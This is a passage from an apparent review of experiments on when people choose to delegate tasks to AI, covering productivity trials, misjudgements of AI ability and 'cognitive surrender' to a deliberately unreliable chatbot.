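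This resembles the test of habit that gives people hard tasks before easy ones. People who had done two hard tasks with AI used it more on the easy tasks than the control group did, as we would expect if they were acting out of habit. Some of their explanations also fit reflexive delegation. One wrote "I used AI because it was there", and another said they were already using the chatbot.

The result has other possible explanations. Participants who were made to use the chatbot may have thought the researchers wanted them to use it. They had also learned how it worked, which made the next request a little easier. The researchers acknowledge that the result could be simple inertia. They measured it within a single session, so it does not show that people form a lasting habit after two requests.

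The researchers also argue that using AI made the illusion worse. After the last task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the tasks were faster to do alone. Those who had started with the chatbot agreed less, by about a third of a point. But more of them had just chosen to use AI, and they may have been justifying that choice. Participants in general agreed that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. This is hard to reconcile with the large savings people predicted in the second study, unless doing the tasks corrects some of the error.

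People who chose AI in the third study took about 7 seconds longer than those who did not, and reported slightly more effort. In the second study, AI reduced effort. The results probably differ because people in the third study chose when to use AI, and were more likely to use it when they found a task difficult. Only the second study, which used random assignment, can show how the chatbot affected effort.

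None of the three studies controlled for participants' motivation or incentives. People filling in an online survey may want to finish quickly and care little whether their review of a water bottle is good. They might behave differently at work, where a mistake could have consequences for them.

### Programmers working on their own projects

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Even when AI was allowed, they could choose not to use it.

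The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. With so few programmers, the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were further off than the programmers, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Like the people doing short tasks, the programmers had a fair idea of how long their own work would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long jobs from short ones, but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times.

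Screen recordings showed that programmers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for replies and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI slowed them down more on the problems they knew best. In terms of the formula, these programmers were unusually likely to succeed alone, and with little time or effort, so the AI had to be very good to be worth asking.

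The programmers used AI on about five in six of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, even though it slowed them down. Some said they used it more than usual because of the experiment, but those who said they used it as they normally would slowed down about as much. Some also found the work less tiring with AI and may have given up speed for ease, though that would not explain why they thought they had been faster.

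The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the programmers used tools from the first half of 2025. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with a 9% slowdown.

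Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the figures show, because the people and tasks missing from the trial were those for which AI was expected to save the most time.

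The refusals are evidence about delegation. One programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. But the first trial gives good reason not to treat a strong preference as proof that people are saving time. A reanalysis suggests that programmers' expectations were at least partly right. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

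The tools have improved much since. In the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains an AI model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as people using the company's older model, Opus 4.6, did in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot did not measure how much time either model saves compared with working alone. But if one model can nearly halve the time people need with another, a slowdown measured in early 2025 is a poor guide to the effect of current tools.

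Delegating a task to AI may create more work for someone else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised programmers' productivity more than they raised the companies' software output. After companies adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes. A programmer who considers only the time they save will therefore overestimate what the company gains.

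### Who chooses to ask

People also differ in how readily they ask. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, 810 unpaid volunteers who wanted to learn about their own decision-making style each judged ten claims about food, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two". They chose to see ChatGPT's verdict 30% of the time. The researchers had generated the verdicts in 2023, so participants could not discuss them with the chatbot.

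The researchers measured buck-passing, the tendency to leave decisions to others, with questionnaire items such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." People who scored low looked at ChatGPT's verdict 25% of the time, compared with 33% for people who scored high. This difference is modest, and the evidence for it weakened after the researchers controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI (p = 0.06). A careful decision-making style did not predict whether people asked, although careful people spent longer reading the explanations.

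How much people thought they knew seems to have mattered more than buck-passing. Those who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average had about 80% higher odds of looking than those who rated it above average. People who scored one standard deviation above the average on buck-passing had odds about a third higher than those who scored one below it. People who thought chatbots were usually right also looked more often.

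When ChatGPT's verdict was correct, participants judged 90% of statements correctly if they looked at it and 84% if they did not, a difference of 6 percentage points. When the verdict was wrong, they judged 23% correctly if they looked and 57% if they did not, a difference of 34 points. On these figures, looking improves overall accuracy only if ChatGPT is right more than 85% of the time.

In the experiment, the AI was right 60% of the time because the researchers had deliberately included extra errors. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not that it would be wrong so often. At that rate, looking at its answers should have made people about 10 points less accurate. But ChatGPT's real answers had been right on 27 of the 30 statements the researchers tried, and with that accuracy, looking would have made people about 2 points more accurate. These are rough estimates, since people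 probably looked more often when they were unsure and would have made more mistakes anyway. Still, choosing to look could be overreliance in the experiment but sensible outside it.

### Enjoying the work

*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight people give to enjoyment, which the cost-benefit formula leaves out. Eight hundred people played a manager assigning projects to a human worker or an AI. For each project, they saw how accurate the human and the AI would be, and how much more or less the worker would enjoy it than their other work.

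In the first experiment, with 200 people, participants gave up some accuracy for enjoyment. It took about 3.5 points of enjoyment, on a scale that went up to 100, to offset each percentage point by which the AI was more accurate than the worker. Dislike carried more weight than enjoyment. About 3 points of dislike offset one point of accuracy, compared with 4 points of enjoyment.

The other 600 people also saw whether each project had low, medium or high stakes. The enjoyment needed to offset 10 points of accuracy rose from about 30 points at low stakes to 40 at medium and 61 at high. Even at high stakes, participants considered enjoyment as well as accuracy when choosing a worker.

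These participants were deciding about an imaginary employee's work, and they had exact figures for accuracy and enjoyment. A person choosing whether to ask a chatbot has no such figures, and may care more about their own boredom than about someone else's. Enjoyment can also be a reason to ask. In the Stanford team's third study, one participant used the chatbot partly for the fun of seeing what it would come up with.

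### Difficulty as a guide

Across the Stanford experiments, people asked the chatbot more often when tasks were harder. Participants in the third study were also more likely to use AI if they found the tasks difficult. Asking for help with harder tasks is a reasonable rule of thumb, since the chatbot saved time on them on average. But a harder task does not always mean more time saved, as the individual tasks in the second study show.

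| Task | Version | Time with the chatbot, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Write a five-sentence product review | Harder | 89 seconds faster |
| Make a longer passage clearer | Harder | 81 seconds faster |
| Name five other words for "enjoy" | Harder | 57 seconds faster |
| Summarise 200 words | Harder | 37 seconds faster |
| Add seven numbers | Harder | 31 seconds faster |
| Summarise 50 words | Easy | 23 seconds faster |
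| Judge the longer version of a moral dilemma | Harder | 22 seconds slower |
| Name one Olympic medallist | Easy | 31 seconds slower |
| Name the colour that white and black make | Easy | 35 seconds slower |
| Name the colour that six colours make | Harder | 41 seconds slower |

The chatbot saved the most time on questions that required writing or editing several sentences. On three questions that needed only a word or a name, including the harder colour question, people took longer with it than without it. Someone who asks the chatbot because the colour question puzzles them may get a better answer, but probably not a quicker one.

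People also did 43% of the harder tasks without the chatbot. Some of them could probably have saved a minute or more by using it, so working alone would be underreliance if they cared about time. Overreliance is easier to notice in these experiments because the researchers set out to study it, but task difficulty misled people into both overusing and underusing the chatbot.

Some people may also have had a good reason to ask, even when the chatbot saved no time on average. Finding one other word for "enjoy" was no faster with the chatbot overall, yet 54% of participants used it. One person in the third study explained that they could not think of a word, and someone who is stuck may save a lot of time by asking. But few adults can have been stuck on which day comes two days after Monday, and about a fifth of participants used the chatbot for that too.

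## Experiments on what people believe the AI and they themselves can do

In the Stanford experiments, the difficulty of a task was an unreliable guide to how much time the chatbot would save. Difficulty can also mislead people about whether an AI will get the answer right. In the cost-benefit formula, p(AI) is the AI's chance of getting it right, which people usually have to guess from how the task looks and what they have seen the AI do. They also have to guess p(self), their own chance of success, and researchers have found mistakes in both guesses.

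### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people predict an AI's performance much as they would predict a person's. They call this human projection. On their account, people think of the AI as having one level of ability in a field such as mathematics, and expect a more able AI to do better on every problem in it. People also assume that what is hard for humans is hard for the AI:

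perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection. Suppose humans get a problem wrong 80% of the time and an AI gets it wrong 20% of the time. Someone who does not project at all (λ = 0) expects the AI to get it wrong 20% of the time, while someone who projects halfway (λ = 0.5) expects 50%.

If this account is right, people should expect the AI to do worse on problems that humans find harder. Their opinion of the AI should also fall more when it fails on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rise more when it solves a hard problem than an easy one.

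This is good reasoning about people. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils solve 99% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones, and weak pupils solve 90% and 30%. If the pupil fails an easy problem, the chance that they are strong drops from 50% to 9%, but if they fail a hard one, it drops only to 22%. Solving a hard problem raises the chance to 73%, and solving an easy one barely changes it. But if an AI is equally likely to fail easy and hard problems, failing an easy one is no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

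### Predicting ChatGPT's maths results

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 and to adults online. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. All the adults solved the easiest problems, and 92% got the hardest wrong. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of human difficulty.

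Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results. Each person tried ten of the problems, stated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one, and could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. Another 222 people predicted the results of a randomly chosen human.

On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, when it actually solved about 80% of both. People can therefore judge an AI's overall accuracy well and still give it the wrong tasks.

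People's expectations of other humans fell from 85% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest, about twice as steeply as their expectations of ChatGPT. The gentler slope for ChatGPT may partly reflect a belief that machines are good at maths, even if people also project human difficulty onto it only in part. The people who were most optimistic about other humans expected difficulty to matter about as little for humans as other people expected it to matter for ChatGPT.

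The experiment probably encouraged projection, since people had just struggled with each problem themselves. Someone who pastes a problem into a chatbot without reading it has no such experience to judge by. Dreyfuss and Raux also decline to call projection an error, since human performance is a natural starting point for people who know little about how an AI works.

To test how people learn, the researchers asked 809 people to predict whether ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, showed them its result on a different problem, and let them revise their predictions. As expected, a success on a very hard problem raised people's estimates by about 13 percentage points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

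### Sixty rounds of feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux used two sets of problems to test whether people correct such beliefs once they have seen enough results. Humans solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the harder "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants gave each of 60 problems, half of them blue, to either a random human or the AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. They then chose who would answer ten more problems of each colour.

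| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for green, human for blue | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 13.2 |
| Human for both | 10.1 |
| AI for blue, human for green | 8.9 |

The researchers presented the AI to 59 people as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58, they called it a "black box" and avoided wording that suggested a person. In the final choice, 34% of the Morgan group used the AI for both colours, compared with 15% of the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group made the best choice, which was to use the AI for green and humans for blue (55% compared with 73%).

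Dreyfuss and Raux explain why feedback may not correct projection. People see results only for the tasks they hand over, so someone who thinks the AI is hopeless never uses it and never finds out otherwise. Someone who does use it may misread the results. The AI does far better than humans on green problems and slightly worse on blue ones. Anyone who believes in a single level of ability will see the green results and expect the AI to be better at blue problems too. Even after seeing it do slightly worse on those, they will still think it more able overall. In the researchers' model, people who project fully end up using the AI for everything or for nothing, even when it would be best to use it for only one kind of task.

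Participants did better than the model predicts for people who project fully, since more than half made the best choice even with Morgan. Some of the others may have been unlucky, because someone who split the 30 blue problems evenly between humans and the AI would see the AI do at least as well as the humans about a quarter of the time by chance. But bad luck cannot explain the difference between Morgan and the black box. People also expected more from Morgan from the start, but the difference remained when the researchers controlled for this.

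An earlier run with 309 people also found that fewer of them used the black box for everything, but it did not find that more of them made the best choice. Many of those participants seem not to have realized that green problems were harder for humans, so the researchers labeled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" and ran the experiment again. The evidence that the black box improved people's choices therefore comes from only 117 people. Using the AI for everything also lost people only about one right answer in 20, while refusing to use it at all would have lost them more than four.

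### Unreasonable mistakes

Projection can also put people off a useful AI. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to the closest one in a library of human-approved answers. When the match is wrong, Dewey gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

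The researchers found five pairs of real failures like this, in which parents had asked the same thing in different words. Other parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable human would be much more likely to make one mistake than the other. In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three good answers from Dewey followed by two failures, which were the more reasonable mistakes for some parents and the less reasonable ones for others.

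Confidence in the accuracy of the chatbot Dewey fell 80% more among parents who saw its less reasonable mistakes than among parents who saw its more reasonable ones. When offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39% of the first group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the second. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group had used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second. Those are only about 6 and 15 people, so the evidence about actual use is much weaker than the evidence about beliefs.

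Parents who gave up on Dewey because of its odd mistakes may have relied on it too little. A parent would be right to find another adviser if a human one confused car seats with baby food. But Dewey's odd mistakes came from the same matching process as its good answers, and users rated most of its answers as very useful.

### From one answer to the next

People also have to judge from an AI's answer in one field how well it will answer in another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected nearly 19,000 such judgements. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 types of test, covering subjects such as law, literature and logic.

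For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. When they did, wrong answers tended to affect their estimates more than right ones. The researchers trained a program to predict these revisions, and it predicted that people would revise their estimates after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

People were often wrong about which abilities go together. Llama-2, a model from Meta, solved an economics problem about income and saving but failed at arithmetic with small whole numbers. It kept track of players swapping positions in one football question but not in another worded almost identically. In both cases, seeing the model's correct answer had made people more confident that it would get the other question right.

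A more capable AI can make more mistakes in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine an AI that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. People learn to give the first one only arithmetic, and it is always right. When they see the other one succeed at advanced calculus, they conclude that it can do all mathematics, so they also give it basic calculus, which it gets wrong. It still gives more right answers in total, so whether people are worse off depends on how harmful the mistakes are.

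The evidence that this happens with real models is weak. The researchers scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest for users who would ask an AI whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. It scored lowest for users who would ask only if they were 99% sure it would be right, but all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392. The researchers also calculated the scores from beliefs their program predicted, not from beliefs people stated about each model.

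*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people expect an AI that is better at one topic to be better at others too. In January 2023, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. The researchers had chosen AIs and people with similar scores on each topic.

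Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3 more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. Other participants saw the true scores after every set. Their estimates improved over the first four to six sets and changed little after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Even with feedback, participants expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person. The AIs' abilities were actually about as closely linked across topics as the people's were. Participants noticed some strengths and weaknesses, but their estimates of the AI's ability in each topic stayed too close to its average. Someone who thinks this way will ask an AI too often about its weak topics and not often enough about its strong ones.

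This is consistent with the finding of Vafa and colleagues that one answer usually changes nothing, because participants in the trivia study saw many scores out of 12, and each score is much stronger evidence than a single answer.

### Expecting the AI to choose as they would

Some tasks that people delegate, such as choosing an investment, have no answer that is right for everyone, so p(AI) depends on whether the AI will choose what the person would have wanted. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), participants made choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close.

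In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what the average participant had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. People also tended to predict that GPT-4o would make the same choice as they had. He and colleagues describe both tendencies with one formula:

expected AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

ρ measures how much people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how well they recognise the ways it differs from humans in general. Suppose a woman would put $80 of every $100 into a risky fund, the average person would put in $50, and the AI would put in $30. If ρ and r are both 0.5, she expects the AI to put in 40 + 25 − 10 = $55. That is $25 less than she wants, but the AI will actually put in $50 less, so she may delegate a choice she should have made herself.

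According to the researchers' model, people with unusual preferences can do better than others because they expect a larger mismatch with the AI and are more likely to decide for themselves. People who had used AI more did not seem to be any better at predicting its choices.

### Knowing which problems one can solve

To delegate well, people also need to know which problems they can solve themselves. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this in 2018 for *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, using an image-recognition program instead of a chatbot. People labeled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each. Some could also delegate a photograph to the program. They knew its overall accuracy but did not see its answer, and they earned five cents for each correct label, whether their own or the program's.

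| Who labeled the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the program | 74.0% |
| The program alone | 77.0% |
| The program, with people labeling the ones it was unsure about | 87.0% |

The option to delegate helped so little that the improvement may have been chance. People would have earned more by delegating everything. The best result came from a rule the researchers applied afterwards. The program gave each label a score for how likely it was to be right, and when the highest score was lower than people's average accuracy, the researchers used a person's answer instead of the program's.

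People delegated about 2% of the photographs that everyone could label and about 18% of those that 70% of people could label. The rate did not rise any further for harder photographs, even those that hardly anyone could label.

In a second experiment, 453 people also rated how certain they were about each photograph, from 1 to 4. When they kept a photograph, they labeled it correctly 43% of the time if they were least certain and 87% of the time if they were most certain. The researchers advised one group to delegate whenever they were not fully certain, and automatically delegated those photographs for another group. Both groups delegated far more than people who had received no advice, but accuracy was only 1.9 points higher in the advised group and 2.7 points higher in the automatic group. Neither group reliably beat the program working alone.

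Fügener and colleagues conclude that people delegate badly because they do not know their own abilities. Reluctance to use the program does not explain the result, since people followed its advice when they received it. The photographs that a person got wrong were also harder for the program, which mislabeled roughly a third of them, compared with 23% of all photographs. Even so, someone who knew exactly which photographs they would get wrong, and delegated only those, would have labeled about 90% correctly overall.

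### Beliefs that justify delegating

The cost-benefit formula assumes that people form a belief about the AI and then decide whether to use it. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found signs that the decision can also shape the belief. In two experiments with 5,639 people in total, participants chose between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Some could instead delegate the choice to another participant, and others to an AI, about which the researchers told them almost nothing. Those who delegated would never learn which charity received the money.

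People delegated more often when they could leave the choice to an AI than to another person. In earlier research that Hüholt and Szech review, people mostly objected to machines making moral decisions, largely because they thought machines lacked the necessary abilities. But most of those participants were judging imaginary cases, not facing a difficult choice they could hand over.

In the second experiment, participants rated how capable AI is of making moral decisions. Those who could delegate to an AI rated it as more capable than those who could not, especially when the donation was real. The researchers had decided at random who could delegate to an AI, so the difference did not arise because people who already thought well of AI had chosen that option. Hüholt and Szech suggest that some people raised their opinion of AI to justify handing over a choice they did not want to be responsible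 for.

People may also have taken the offer of an AI as a hint that the researchers considered it competent, though this would not easily explain why the effect was stronger when the donation was real. People should find it easier to fool themselves about an AI's moral decisions than about its arithmetic, because it is harder to check whether the moral decisions are good.

### How human and AI difficulty differ now

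Even professionals can misjudge what an AI can do. As He and colleagues recount, Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in 2023 because GPT-4 did well at some tasks and badly at others that seemed similar. Access to GPT-4 could make management consultants perform worse when a task was beyond its abilities.

Current models are far more capable, but their abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team based the questions on ones that at least one leading model had got wrong. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. People attempted a quarter of the questions and got about 91% of those right, even though the researchers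 had removed any that fewer than three in four people could solve. The best models are therefore more accurate than a typical person even on questions chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI.

Models and people are still weak at different things. On questions about maths and following rules, models were right 98% of the time and people 76%. On questions that tested vision, models were right 83% of the time and people 84%. Across 19 narrower categories, models tended to do worse where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest categories, though people found them easy.

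How hard people found the maths problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's study did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve them, but in the Google team's study, models tended to do better on the categories that people found harder. This pattern may not hold for everyday requests, because the Google team wrote the questions to make models fail. The team also measured human accuracy on a larger set of questions than it used for the models, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

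The experiments on beliefs all used older systems, from a 2018 image classifier to GPT-4o. Their figures for how often AI is right are out of date, and so is any advice based on them, such as giving easy maths problems to a human. Their findings about people may have lasted better. If people still judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people, they will now underrely on AI for hard problems in text and overrely on it for simple-looking tasks with pictures. For example, someone who photographs sixty receipts and asks for the total may worry about the addition, because adding sixty numbers is hard for people, but the chatbot is more likely to misread a receipt than to add wrongly.

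A single test also doesn't reliably predict what a model will do next. The Google team asked each question in four slightly different versions and tried each version several times. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake on any of the four versions, it usually did so on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A person who can count the mugs in one picture can almost certainly count them in the next, but that is less safe to assume of an AI.

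## Experiments on accepting the AI's answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people decide whether to use a chatbot's answer in three experiments with 1,372 people. They gave participants short puzzles and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly set up to be right about some puzzles and wrong about others.

The experiments test Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and the theory adds AI as System 3. People can use System 3 to support their own thinking or to replace it.

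Shaw and Nave use "offloading" to mean using a tool to support one's own thinking. For example, someone who works out which figures to add and then adds them on a calculator is still directing the work. In cognitive surrender, the person barely thinks about the problem, accepts the AI's answer without checking it and treats it as their own. Risko and Gilbert's broader definition of offloading would include this too. Under Shaw and Nave's theory, an AI's answer can also make people think harder, for instance when it contradicts their first guess.

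Surrender is therefore defined by what happens in a person's mind, but the experiments mainly measured whether people opened the chat, what they answered and how confident they were.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Participants solved seven puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

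The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and people could ask it anything or ignore it. If they asked about the puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In Study 1, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
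| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Some of this extra confidence was justified, because they also solved about 5 percentage points more of the puzzles on average. But they were not reliably less confident when the chatbot was wrong about more of their puzzles.

Participants who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure excludes puzzles on which people could have used the chatbot but didn't. People opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles that it would get wrong, so they consulted it and followed its answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

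Even the 42% overstates the harm, because people often give the chatbot's wrong answer unaided. People working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and those given a wrong answer by the chatbot got 68.5% wrong, about 14 points more. If the chatbot made a difference only when people followed it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about a third of those cases (14 out of 42), and people would have been wrong anyway in the rest. This estimate is rough because Shaw and Nave did not record what people thought before they asked.

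### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, all 485 participants had the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was randomly placed. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles with it. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, having it raised accuracy by about 5 points without the time limit and 6 points with it.

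People with a time limit did not open the chat more often than people without one. When they opened it, they followed 67% of its right answers and 72% of its wrong ones, so they showed no sign of telling the two apart. People without a time limit did only a little better, following 80% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave conclude that AI can buffer the effects of time pressure. The chatbot raised people's scores, but there is little evidence that it reduced the effect of the time limit. Across all participants, including those who never opened the chat, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had no chatbot and when the chatbot was right. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, more than people working alone solved with unlimited time. But these people had chosen to use it,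 so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

Study 3 tested whether people would be more careful if accuracy mattered to them. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. It also followed slightly more of the chatbot's right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so its members had not just become more suspicious.

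| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Because the same people got both pay and feedback, the experiment cannot show which mattered. Even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they received.

### Who followed wrong answers

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. In Study 1, people who trusted AI more opened the chat more often, and those whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Trust also predicted whether people followed the AI in Study 2.

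The results are less clear for need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition solved more puzzles when the chatbot was wrong. They also opened the chat less often, which may be part of what protected them. The Stanford team, which used short tasks, found no link between need for cognition and opening the chat. Among people who had opened the chat, those with a higher need for cognition were not reliably less likely to follow it in Study 1 or Study 2. But when Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies, people with a higher need for cognition were more likely to correct a wrong answer after asking.

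Similarly, people who did better on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were much less likely to follow wrong answers in Study 1, but not in Study 2. The relationship was strong in the pooled data. This may have little to do with their attitude to AI, since someone who can solve the puzzle will often see that the chatbot's answer is wrong.

### Surrender or reasonable trust

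The same behaviour could be sensible trust in a tool that is usually right. In Study 1, people with the chatbot averaged about 51% correct, halfway between 71.0% and 31.5%, which is better than the 45.8% for people working alone. If they would behave the same way however accurate the chatbot was, access to it breaks even when

31.5 + q × (71.0 − 31.5) = 45.8

where q is the share of puzzles it gets right. The answer is about 0.36, so a chatbot that was wrong nearly two thirds of the time would do no harm on average.

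In Mei and colleagues' food quiz, ChatGPT had to be right more than 85% of the time for participants to benefit from looking at its verdict, because they were good at the quiz without help and had more to lose. The break-even point also rises when people try harder. In Study 3, with pay and feedback, participants solved 64.2% of the puzzles alone and 63.3% with the chatbot, which puts the break-even point at about 53% by the same calculation. The figure for working alone is imprecise because it comes from one puzzle per person, but it suggests that the unreliable chatbot mainly helped people who were not making much effort.

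Checking also takes time. Suppose someone in the paid group thinks the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and expects to catch half of its mistakes. Leaving the lottery aside, checking gains them an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 cents, or half a cent, per puzzle. If their time is worth $12 an hour, that justifies 1.5 seconds of checking. If they learn that the chatbot is wrong half the time, the gain rises to 5 cents, which justifies 15 seconds.

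Shaw and Nave intended the feedback to help distinguish surrender from trust based on the chatbot's apparent accuracy. People who follow the chatbot because they think it is accurate should follow it less after seeing it fail. Overrides did double, but people still followed 58% of the wrong answers. That could be surrender, or people may have seen too few wrong answers to learn from them. With seven puzzles, someone who opened the chat half the time would have asked about only one or two that it got wrong.

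Shaw and Nave's measure also makes surrender look more certain than it is. Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, which counts as surrender. They corrected it 19.7% of the time, which counts as offloading, and gave a different wrong answer the other 7.1% of the time. Someone would count as surrendering even if they had studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, or had already thought of the tempting answer and wanted to confirm it. Levy (2022) argues in *What does the CRT measure?* that people may do badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test even when they are thinking rationally.

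Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is not inherently irrational and that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice, but they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that "the key issue is calibration", meaning whether people know when AI is helping them think and when it is thinking for them.

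They attribute surrender largely to people treating fluent, confident answers as authoritative. But they did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones, or confident answers with hesitant ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that they did not test whether human-like cues cause people to surrender.

People sometimes have a reason for deferring that an experimenter would not see. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, one student in effect compared p(AI) with p(self), saying that nobody on their team felt they knew more than the AI, "so it was like, why would we not just trust it?"

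### Two measures of accepting advice

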